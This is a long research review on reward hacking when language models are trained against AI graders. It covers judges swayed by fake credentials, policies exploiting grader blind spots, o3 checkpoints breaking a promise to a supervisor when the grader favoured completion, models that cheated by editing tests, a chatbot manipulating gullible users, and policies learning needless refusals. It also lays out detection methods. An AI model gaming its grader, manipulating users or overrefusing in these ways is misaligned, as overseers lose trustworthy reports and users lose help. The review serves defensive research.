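Pictures of brains do little to make an explanation more convincing. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that they added nothing to the effect of the text, and Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) reached a similar conclusion after combining ten experiments of their own with data from an earlier study. A trainer therefore can't assume that every scientific-looking feature will sway a grader, and has to test each one separately.

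### A law exam with two sets of marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must pass an exam. In the written part, they have two hours to read a case and write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues had three language models take the 2025 exam with access to legislation and past rulings. The official examining committee marked the results, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria taken from the committee's documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

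Each cell gives the committee's mark, then GPT-4o's.

| Criterion (maximum mark) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Use of legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Flow of the reasoning (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
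| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

GPT-4o's assessments were close to the committee's on the language of the two better texts and furthest from them on the law. The models being graded had cited provisions that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. GPT-4.1 had also raised a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Its text was so polished that the committee members at first took it for a sound judgment and found the errors only on a closer reading. An expert grader in a hurry might have missed them.

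A policy trained on GPT-4o's marks would gain little reward from learning the law. GPT-4o gave 28 out of 30 for legal provisions to texts that deserved zero, so a text that cited the law perfectly could earn at most two more marks. The narrow range of the total scores matters less, because GRPO rescales scores within each group and GPT-4o at least ranked the worst text last.

It is unclear whether GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it did the marking. Karp and colleagues say in their results that it did, but their description of the marking procedure mentions only the criteria and the text to be marked. If GPT-4o did have the analysis, its marks are harder to excuse.

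Three texts on one case, marked by one model from 2024, are also weak evidence about judges in general. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that a model that is weak at a task may also be a poor judge of it. The exam fits this, as do the clinical reviews in LongJudgeBench, on which judges did little better than guessing. But in Arunkumar's study of denied requests, which also involved legal rules, GPT-6 Luna was nearly always right when given a precise question about the outcome. GPT-4o's failure may therefore be partly due to its age and the broad criteria it had to apply.

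### Labels that judges follow but rarely mention

Credentials are even easier to add to an answer than technical terms. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) showed GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and asked it to pick the better answer and explain why. Below each pair, they added a made-up line giving each answer's source. When the line attributed the first answer to a human expert and the second to an unknown source, GPT-4o chose the first in 62 pairs. When they swapped the labels, it chose the first in 44. The same swap with "human author" in place of "human expert" changed the count by only 7, so much of the effect seems to come from the claim of expertise.

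Dates had a larger effect. GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72 pairs when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and in 42 when the labels were swapped. It never mentioned a label in its explanations, and justified its choices by qualities such as clarity and completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested six judges and added labels about the author's education, age, gender and ethnicity. Some of the largest effects were on short stories. Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and swapping "educated" and "uneducated" shifted Qwen3-235B's by 74. Gender had almost no effect on any judge.

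Most of the judges rarely or never mentioned the labels that had swayed them. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B were exceptions on factual questions, mentioning the date in 46% and 57% of their explanations. The date still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% and 46% of explanations, although it hardly changed their choices. A trainer who reads a judge's explanations to find out what influences it could therefore miss an influential label or worry about one with little effect.

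A judge that can't check an answer has some reason to trust an expert over an unknown source, or to doubt medical advice from 1950. That reasoning no longer holds in training if the policy can label its own answers. In these experiments the researchers wrote the labels outside the answers. A policy could only claim expertise inside its own text, and judges may give such claims less weight. But Moon and colleagues put a "correct code" comment inside programs, and it raised acceptance of wrong programs.

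*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a way to measure this kind of influence. The judge is given the same two texts with no labels, with true labels, with the labels swapped, and with a credible badge that carries no information. Any consistent change in its verdicts must come from the labels. For an expert subject, a trainer could put the badge in the answer's opening sentence, where a policy could write it.

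### From swayed graders to trained policies

None of these experiments trained a policy, so they don't show whether a policy would learn to use equations, neuroscience or credentials to raise its reward.

The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues come closest to testing whether models use technical terms or references in place of knowledge, but language models rather than doctors rated the accuracy, and the ratings can't show whether this happened. Wen and colleagues trained policies that learned to invent more believable evidence, but the people checking it lacked time rather than expertise.

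A direct test would train the same policy twice on questions from one field, such as drug interactions. The judge would be given only the question and the policy's answer in one run, and a pharmacist's answer as well in the other. At several points in each run, the researchers would count the technical terms and references in the answers and check whether each reference exists and supports the claim. Pharmacists who didn't know which run an answer came from would check a sample for accuracy, including how often the policy reversed a relation, as in the warfarin example.

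The second run is necessary because a policy that learns pharmacology will probably use more technical terms too. If the policy in the first run were exploiting the grader, its use of terms and references would rise without the improvement in accuracy seen in the second run. Checking the answers would be practical if the effect were large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% correct, the pharmacists would need to check about 95 answers from each run. For a difference between 60% and 50%, they would need about 390.

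## Whether policies learn where their grader is weak

The test with pharmacists would show whether a policy uses technical terms in place of knowledge, but not whether it does so only in subjects that its grader can't check. If a policy invents references in every answer, somebody who knows one of the fields will probably notice. It is much harder to catch a policy that invents them only in subjects where its grader is weak.

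### A habit, a rule or a picture of the grader

Suppose a policy trains on questions in English and Swahili under a grader that reads English well and Swahili badly, and the policy ends up inventing references. It may have learned to invent them whatever the question. It may have learned a rule tied to a kind of input, such as inventing references when the prompt is in Swahili. Or it may have learned to predict what the grader will miss, and invent references when it predicts that the grader won't catch them.

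| What the policy learned | New English questions | New Swahili questions | New Swahili questions, once the policy believes a fluent speaker is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Invents | Invents | Invents |
| Rule tied to Swahili | Doesn't | Invents | Invents |
| Picture of the grader | Doesn't | Invents | Stops |

The questions have to be new because a policy can memorise what earned reward on a training question without learning anything more general. The last column also requires changing what the policy believes about its grader while keeping the questions the same. Adding a sentence to the prompt is a weak way to do this. An untrained model may also write more carefully when told that an expert will read its work, so the same test needs to be run on an untrained model.

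A policy can learn a rule that closely matches its grader's weaknesses without having any concept of a grader. If the grader catches invented references in English but not in Swahili, then under GRPO an invented reference lowers an answer's score relative to the others in its group only when the prompt is in English. The policy can see the prompt's language, so it can learn to invent references only in Swahili. It would keep following that rule even if a fluent Swahili speaker took over the grading. A policy that represented what the grader could check would change its behaviour in response to the new grader, but it could also cheat in languages that never came up in training.

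### Tricks that spread by repetition

The results of the experiments by Lyu and colleagues can be explained without assuming that the policy had an internal model of the grader. A trick took over after the judge had rewarded it a few hundred times (234 to 804 in the main runs), and the trick that was rewarded most rapidly took over first.

Six further runs each had two planted tricks, one that the policy produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. In all six, the policy first exploited the trick with the higher product of production rate and acceptance rate. In four of them, that was the trick the judge accepted less often. A policy that already had information about its judge's weaknesses would have started with the other one. In three of those four, the trick accepted more often became dominant later, after the policy had tried both many times. In the fourth, the policy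 had stopped producing the trick accepted more often and stayed with the other.

This is ordinary reinforcement of whatever the policy happens to try. It doesn't establish that the policy learned a habit it uses regardless of difficulty. Each policy was trained and tested on problems of the same difficulty, so a rule that applied only to hard problems would have produced the same results.

### What a judge passes on to new questions

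Yue and Vance tested directly what a policy carries over to questions it hasn't seen. In 814 runs, they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

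The graders included an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that were given no reference answer, and graders whose errors Yue and Vance placed by hand. At the usual threshold, a probability of 0.5 that the answer is correct, the judges accepted most answers, and policies learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strict setting, a judge accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers. At the matched setting, it accepted as many of them as the answer key did.

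Policies memorised which wrong answers a judge rewarded on individual questions. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained against it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, about 9% as large. Another grader accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula no model could predict. After training, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new ones, about the rate expected by chance.

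Policies also transferred little knowledge to new questions. When choosing which new questions to answer, policies trained with the answer key did no better than the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained when they disagreed. Using the best graders' knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

### Twelve answers about former states

Doubt about a kind of question did spread. Seventeen training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and Llama answered 12 correctly before training. The strict judges rejected between 8 and 11 of those 12 answers. A judge could reject an answer even when it gave that answer a high probability of being correct. One judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but its threshold was 0.98.

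Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day countries. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former states' capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with each of four strict judges, it refused to answer for 89% to 98% of those 187 and for 1% to 6% of the present-day capitals. Qwen refused for 53% to 82% of the former states' capitals it could name before training.

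Strictness accounts for part of this. One grader was an answer key that also rejected correct answers at random, often enough to make the policies abstain as much overall. With that grader, Llama refused 50% of the former capitals and Qwen 19%. To isolate the rest of the effect, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections into a fixed grader and set only the verdicts on the twelve answers by hand. The table shows how many of the former capitals the policies then refused.

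| Of the twelve correct answers, rejected | Llama, strict setting | Qwen, strict setting | Llama, matched setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | – |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | – |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The last column is the most striking, because the grader was no stricter than an answer key and the policies abstained on only 6% to 8% of ordinary test questions. All three runs with the twelve rejected lost more than any of the three with the twelve accepted. Real judges at that setting caused smaller losses, since they rejected between two and six of the twelve. Llama lost an average of 42% and 38% of the former capitals with two of these judges, and 3% and 7% with the other two. Results also varied widely between runs, from 10% to 68% with the judge that averaged 42%.

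A small number of examples may be enough because a single "I don't know" gets a large advantage when the rest of its group says "Rome" and the judge wrongly rejects that answer. The policy gives up true reward to avoid the rejection, which is a simple form of what Lang and colleagues call overjustification.

The policies could still name most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states it had refused to answer about, and Qwen did so for 90%.

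### A rule about the question, not a prediction of the judge

One strict judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. After training against this judge, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day countries. This would be expected if the policy had learned only how often the judge accepted each kind of answer. Abstaining earned 0.5, while answering earned an average of 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day countries. A policy that could predict the judge's individual verdicts would have earned more by answering the former-state questions that the judge would accept, but Llama refused between 62% and 95% of those, depending on the judge.

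Llama showed slight signs of having learned individual verdicts. Where one strict judge rejected a former capital and another accepted it, Llama refused it 17 points more often after training with the judge that rejected it (95% interval 4 to 30). Llama may instead have learned a rule based on a finer distinction than the one between former and present-day states.

The policies may also have learned a broader category than the one the researchers named. After training with one of the strict judges, Qwen refused to name 61% of the capitals it knew of little-known present-day places, compared with 17% after training with equally frequent random rejections. Similarly, among questions of the form "In what country is X?" that Llama had answered correctly and almost without variation, it refused 83% after training with the strict judges, 42% with random rejections and 3% with the answer key.

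Yue and Vance put several kinds of grader error on one scale, dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions.

| Error in the grader | Share carried over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by an unpredictable formula | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges don't | 0.09 |
| Rejects correct answers that a strict judge doubts | 0.17–0.27 |
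| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects most correct answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A grader's error spread to new questions to the extent that the policy could recognise the error's pattern in the question or in its own answer. When the pattern was in the answer, the policy developed a habit. In all eight runs, training with the grader that accepted long wrong answers made policies write longer answers to new questions. In one run with a smaller model and no penalty for drifting from the starting point, the policy answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

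Policies also learned a general habit from false rejections when the rejections fell on all kinds of question. On one dataset, string matching against the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers, without favouring any category. After training, Llama abstained on 70% of new questions, and in four of six Qwen runs the model answered "I don't know" to every question.

Replacing one judge with a majority vote of five didn't help at the strict setting. The policies still refused 95% (Llama) and 85% (Qwen) of the former-capital questions, because the judges mostly doubted the same answers. A grader with no knowledge of its own did much better. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. They rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed, and "I don't know" otherwise. These policies refused 11% and 9% of the former-capital questions,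 and their true reward averaged within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of that of policies trained with the answer key. The method worked badly for Qwen on one dataset, where the model was often wrong even when its samples agreed.

Changing twelve verdicts changed the behaviour, which is strong evidence that policies learn rules tied to a kind of question, at least in short factual answers. We don't yet know whether the same happens in longer work. Yue and Vance looked for a similar pattern in open-ended requests but trained no policy, because the judges' false rejections there didn't concentrate on any category.

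### When the prompt describes the grader

In an earlier experiment, a model had already learned a rule tied to particular people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about something harmful they wanted to do. Most users approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged the harmful act. The prompt included background on each user, and the minority's background suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

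Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It scored the same as the original model on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, because those tests contained nothing to identify the minority.

The user was also the grader here, so the model would behave the same way whether it had learned a rule about the prompt or a representation of the grader. The model still targeted the minority when the background didn't describe them as gullible, which favours the rule because it means the model needed only a cue that correlated with their approval. Other work confirms that a cue is enough. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a model for breaking one of its rules only in requests written in a certain style. Violations rose from 8% to 82% on requests in that style but barely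 rose on plainly worded ones.

Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the particular annotator who will grade it, which makes that annotator's weaknesses harder to target. A policy could still target graders' weakness in a language or subject, because the prompt shows which language and subject are involved.

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

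*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) measures the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards, which the paper calls reward-seeking. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what different parties wanted. One copy might be trained on documents saying that OpenAI's grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while users preferred single ones, and another on documents saying the reverse. None of the documents showed a model acting on these preferences.

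The two parties had to disagree because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. Following the grader's preference could then have been an attempt to please the user.

If $R$ is the rate of some behaviour, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

$R_1$ is the rate when the grader supposedly wants the behaviour, and $R_2$ is the rate when it supposedly wants the opposite. A positive $\Delta$ means the model sides with the grader over the other party.

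They applied this to four checkpoints from one training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. $\Delta$ changed little between checkpoints when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints just learned the documents better.

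In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership valued task completion, and the other valued honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | $\Delta$ (from the rounded rates) |
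|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

After learning that the grader favoured completion, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it had before reading any documents. Its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader favoured honesty. A simple habit of finishing tasks no matter what can't explain that difference.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On a question of coding style unrelated to that exploit, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the version that had learned to cheat shifted 86. For Kimi K2.5, the original shifted 2 points and the cheating version 15. Learning one exploit may therefore make a model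 more responsive to its grader in general, though the effect varied greatly between the two models.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows with training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was weak or uncertain in some tests. The researchers repeatedly had to adjust their documents and fine-tuning to get reliable results, so a null result on another model would be hard to interpret. The fine-tuning might also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

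The study is also limited as evidence about graders with partial understanding, because its documents described what the grader preferred but not what it could or couldn't recognise. It supports the idea that a model can have a picture of its grader's preferences, but it doesn't show that o3 had worked out its grader's weaknesses from training.

The best hint that policies learn where their grader is weak comes from an Anthropic report on Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues cite. The model's internal activations differed between training environments that were easier to hack and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. However, an environment can be easy to hack for many reasons besides a grader that can't follow the work.

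### A language or subject the grader can't read

Nobody appears to have shown a policy getting worse only in a language or subject that its grader can't understand. The lost capitals come closest, but the problem there was mostly strict grading rather than missing knowledge. When Yue and Vance put questions from another dataset directly to one judge, it answered correctly in most cases where it had rejected a correct answer (81% for Qwen's answers and 67% for Llama's). The policies also declined to answer more often, whereas the concern is that they would answer carelessly.

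A smaller result from Yue and Vance bears on carelessness. On the one dataset where strict judges still accepted enough wrong answers to test this, policies were more willing to answer new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted the wrong answer. The effect was about 15 points (95% interval 6 to 24) and went in the expected direction in 18 of 20 comparisons between judges. Policies had apparently learned something about which questions were worth a guess under their own judge. Nobody has identified what those questions had in common, so it isn't known whether subject matter played a part.

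The evidence is thinner for languages. Liu and colleagues trained a policy on the translation scorer alone, without their language check, and it wrote nearly all its translations in the wrong language. The scorer's weakness was general across languages, and the policy can have behaved well in few of them, if any.

A grader's errors can be concentrated in one language. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) used a program that required an exact match to check answers to the same mathematics problems in different languages. It rejected 64% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers in Japanese, 12% in English and 7% in Chinese. Almost all the rejected Japanese answers had the number in angle brackets, which the model used mainly in that language. When they trained a model with an exact-match reward, its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 73.5%, although the program's errors remained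 very uneven across languages. A policy can avoid these rejections by dropping the brackets, which doesn't make its answers any worse. If the judge doubted the content of every Japanese answer, the policy would have no such easy fix, and abstaining or guessing might earn more reward.

The method that Højmark and colleagues used could help settle whether a policy has beliefs about its grader's competence. After training a policy under a judge that reads Swahili badly, researchers could give one copy documents saying that the grader is fluent in Swahili but weak in Yorùbá, and give another copy documents saying the reverse. If each copy answered carelessly in the language its documents said the grader was weak in, the policy would be acting on what it believed about the grader. If both copies were still careless in Swahili, and separate questions confirmed that they had taken in the documents,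 the policy would probably have learned a rule about Swahili.

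## Detecting exploitation during and after training

A trainer can find out that a policy is exploiting its grader without knowing how the policy learned to do it. All six steps of the procedure need stored outputs, so a training run should save every output with its prompt, score and step number. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, explains that people can search saved outputs later to answer questions they hadn't thought of during the run.

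### Step 1: Track the grader's errors on labelled questions

Before training, developers can set aside questions whose answers they can label with a trustworthy check, including some of every type that the grader may judge poorly. At regular intervals during training, they can then have the policy answer these questions and compare the grader's scores with the labels. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with 300 questions every 25 steps, using a panel of stronger models in place of true labels. The main warning sign is that the reward rises while the grader's accuracy on the policy's new answers falls.

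A grader's accuracy can mislead because it depends on the policy's skill as well as the grader's. A grader that accepts every correct answer and half the wrong ones is 75% accurate on a policy that is right half the time, and 95% accurate on one that is right 90% of the time. Tracking the false-acceptance and false-rejection rates separately is safer.

The acceptance rate and the accuracy are enough to calculate the minimum share of accepted answers that are wrong. In one of Wang's pairs, the judge ended up accepting 91% of held-out answers when only 25% were correct. Even if it accepted every correct answer, 66 of every 91 accepted answers, or about 73%, were wrong. With 200 questions, though, the standard error of the accuracy is about 3.5 points, so a small decline in accuracy could be chance.

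Testing on new questions does not help detect exploitation if the training grader also scores the answers, because a trick that fools the grader on one question will often fool it on another. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that reward on held-out questions rose along with the training reward. This is evidence against simple memorisation, but the same judge scored both sets, and the paper acknowledges that it has no independent measure of the judge's reliability.

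Held-out questions can also miss exploitation that a policy has memorised, as happened in Yue and Vance's experiments. Labelling a sample of training answers as well would catch this, but the labels can become less reliable during training. Under one of Wang's judges, the share of training answers with a marked final result fell from at least 73% to at most 2% after step 50, so the labelling script fell back on the last number in the text. Someone should recheck a few labels by hand whenever the answer format changes.

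### Step 2: Count surface features

Length, language, headings, citations, confident phrases and tool calls are very easy to count. Counting outputs by language would have exposed the translation policy that stopped writing in the requested language. *Better Call Reward* (2026) puts different counts on one scale by measuring citations, legal terms and words in standard deviations from the untrained model's average. The paper used the total as a deliberately shallow reward, but the same calculation works as a monitor.

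Evaluators can also search for claims that a grader might take on trust. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions, with Qwen3-32B grading the answers against rubrics. One policy had first learned to imitate answers that a larger model wrote with the rubric in view. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for phrases about rubrics, correctness or length flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a policy prepared by another method. One answer to a physics problem got a perfect score by describing the derivation it should have contained and claiming to meet the criteria.

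The same judge then regraded the flagged answers, with an instruction to give no credit for such claims. The first policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other policy's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge could evidently detect missing content when told to look for it, so the inflated scores came more from the original grading question than from limits in the judge's understanding.

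*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern in a policy trained with a different rubric-based grader. Of the policy's 541 answers to an instruction-following test after training, 56 included an explicit claim to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Its score on the test fell from 77.0 to 73.8.

A drop in a model's effort can also be a warning sign. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trained a model to judge whether programs were correct. The model's reward rose, but its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and its average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were unacceptable, the model could get most of the reward by rejecting everything without running any code.

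Surface counts miss wrong answers that look ordinary. Wrong answers that fooled one of Wang's judges averaged 186 tokens, and those that didn't averaged 183. Counts also raise false alarms. In the healthy run that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes, answers grew longer without earning more reward. A change in a count is a reason to read some outputs and recheck the labelled questions.

### Step 3: Check something the grader can't see

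Evaluators can run a program on more inputs, look up a citation, or compare a short answer with a reference. Each check adds information that the grader didn't have, which makes it more useful than another opinion on the same text. These checks should stay out of the reward, or the policy will start to adapt to them too.

For code, the extra check is a larger test suite. Zhang cites an audit of two public collections of training problems that found 25% to 28.5% of the tasks examined accepted at least one wrong program. A larger suite catches many of these programs but introduces some errors of its own.

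For translation, a separate system can translate the output back into the source language, so that someone who reads only that language can compare the result with the original. This catches invented sentences and reversed meanings, but it misses clumsy wording that the second system repairs. A policy that copies the source without translating it will also pass, so the check needs language identification too.

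Auditors can check a citation by retrieving the source and seeing whether it supports the claim. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* used a language model with live web search for its audit and warns that such an audit makes errors of its own, which can become more frequent over time as the searches become less reliable. An apparent rise in fake citations could therefore come from the search tool. Saving the retrieved pages and rechecking an old batch of citations at each audit would distinguish this from a real rise.

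### Step 4: Damage the content and keep the surface

The trainer can reuse the content edits from the tests before training. These edits make correct outputs wrong without changing how they look. If the score stays the same after an edit, it doesn't depend on the edited content. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for auditing judges, automates much of this by generating edits, checking that they are valid, and listing each case where a judge's score didn't drop.

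*MAWILE* works on fixed texts, but a trainer can repeat the test during training on the policy's latest correct outputs. Suppose that damaging these outputs lowers their average score from 0.8 to 0.4 at the start of training, but only from 0.9 to 0.8 at step 300 (invented numbers). The grader hasn't changed, so if the edits are of the same kinds, the policy has moved towards outputs whose content the grader understands less well. No published run seems to have tracked this, so it is unknown how early the test would give a warning.

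A grader that passes the test can still be fooled, because the policy's own mistakes may be subtler than the planted ones. The test also sometimes finds a flaw that hardly matters in training. *HERALD* (2026) makes similar pairs for search agents to check whether a reward gives a higher score to a copy that breaks the rules about evidence. It also added a violation detector to the training reward, but the detector activated in only 18 of 58,368 training trajectories.

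### Step 5: Have experts check accepted outputs

Experts should check a random sample of the outputs that the grader accepted, without knowing which checkpoint produced each one or what score it got. This is the most direct way to find errors in work that has no answer key. The experts need enough time, because the polish that misleads the grader can also mislead someone who has only a few minutes.

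The sample has to be large enough to show a change. If the share of wrong outputs among accepted ones rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two, the number to check each time is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 10% to 20%, $n$ is about 200, so the experts check 200 outputs before training and 200 after. The formula assumes the outputs are independent, so each one should answer a different prompt.

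| Rise in the share that is wrong | Checks each time, per slice | Before and after, one slice | Before and after, ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 690 | 1,380 | 13,800 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% to 40% | 32 | 64 | 640 |

At ten minutes per output, the 4,000 checks would take about 670 hours, and each further checkpoint would add 330 hours. Ten separate tests also have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. A stricter significance level of 0.5% per slice corrects for this but raises the number of checks to about 340 per slice at each checkpoint, or 6,800 in total.

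Pooling the slices doesn't reduce the number of checks needed if the damage is confined to one of them. Suppose the share of wrong outputs doubles from 10% to 20% in one of ten equal slices. The overall share rises only from 10% to 11%, and detecting that would take nearly 15,000 checks each time. A sensible compromise is to check about 30 outputs in every slice, which is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, and 200 in the one or two slices where the earlier steps found a problem.

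Experts' mistakes make a rise in wrong outputs harder to detect. If experts overlook half the wrong outputs, a rise from 10% to 20% looks like one from 5% to 10%, and the number of checks needed to detect it goes from 200 to about 435.

Under GRPO, an exploit does most harm in groups with few accepted outputs, so any extra checks can go there. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used a full test suite to audit programs that had passed a weaker check, and penalised the exploits they found. When they audited the groups with the fewest passes first, exploitation on LeetCode problems fell close to zero in about ten steps. When they audited groups in random order, 36% to 52% of outputs were still exploits late in training. A targeted sample like this is good for finding exploits, but estimating how common they are still requires a random sample.

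### Step 6: Look for good answers that have disappeared

Checking accepted outputs can't reveal what the policy has stopped writing. The refusals to name former capitals barely affected overall accuracy, and an expert reading accepted answers would have had no reason to notice them. To look for such losses, developers can collect questions in many narrow categories before training, keep those the starting policy answers correctly, and ask them again at each checkpoint.

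Testing whether the policy has lost abilities doesn't require an expert if the questions have short answers that can be checked against a key. Twenty questions per category are enough to detect a large loss. A policy that still answers 90% of a category correctly will miss six or more of the twenty only about 1% of the time, while a policy that now answers only half correctly will miss that many about 98% of the time. Testing a hundred categories takes 2,000 questions. If none has declined, about one will still appear to have done so by chance, and a second set of questions can check whether an apparent loss is real.

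Hard questions should have their own categories. Gupta and Joshi report that one reference-free grader rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. A policy trained with such a grader could stop producing correct answers to hard questions while its results on easy ones look fine.

The probe only covers categories that somebody included. It helps to look for others by reading a sample of rejected outputs and comparing the topics the policy declines to answer before and after training. In open-ended writing, the policy may lose an approach, such as admitting doubt, and people will have to look for that loss.

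### Why a second judge is weak evidence

The easiest check to add is a second language model as a judge, and trainers often find its agreement reassuring. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) trained an agent with a Qwen judge, found that a DeepSeek judge ranked the agent's conversations in nearly the same way, and concluded that the agent was unlikely to be exploiting quirks of Qwen models. That inference is reasonable, but agreement doesn't rule out exploits that work on both judges, such as empty phrases that both score highly.

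Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. For ten judges based on five open models, the correlation was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4.

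Pairs of those three judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Suppose two such judges are each wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong on about 5%, so the second judge is also wrong on about 60% of the items the first gets wrong.

Other comparisons also found that judges share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared prompted language models with a different kind of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they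 accept wrong answers that they would have given too.

These figures come from fixed texts. Training probably makes the problem worse, because it selects outputs that fool the first judge, and many of those will also fool the second. The trainer can still use disagreement between the judges to choose which outputs to read. A second judge adds more when it is very different from the first. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, though the small models were right just 66% of the time. A second judge is most useful when it has the source, the test results or the correct answer, but that kind of check belongs to step 3.

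### Published detectors

Several groups have built detectors that are meant to replace part of this work. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient update that would make the policy more likely to write a given response, using small components added to five layers. They compress this gradient to 1,024 numbers and sort the resulting fingerprints into two clusters. An expert (in the experiments, a strong language model) reads the 16 responses nearest each cluster's centre and decides which cluster contains the exploits. Every other response gets a score based on its distance from the two centres.

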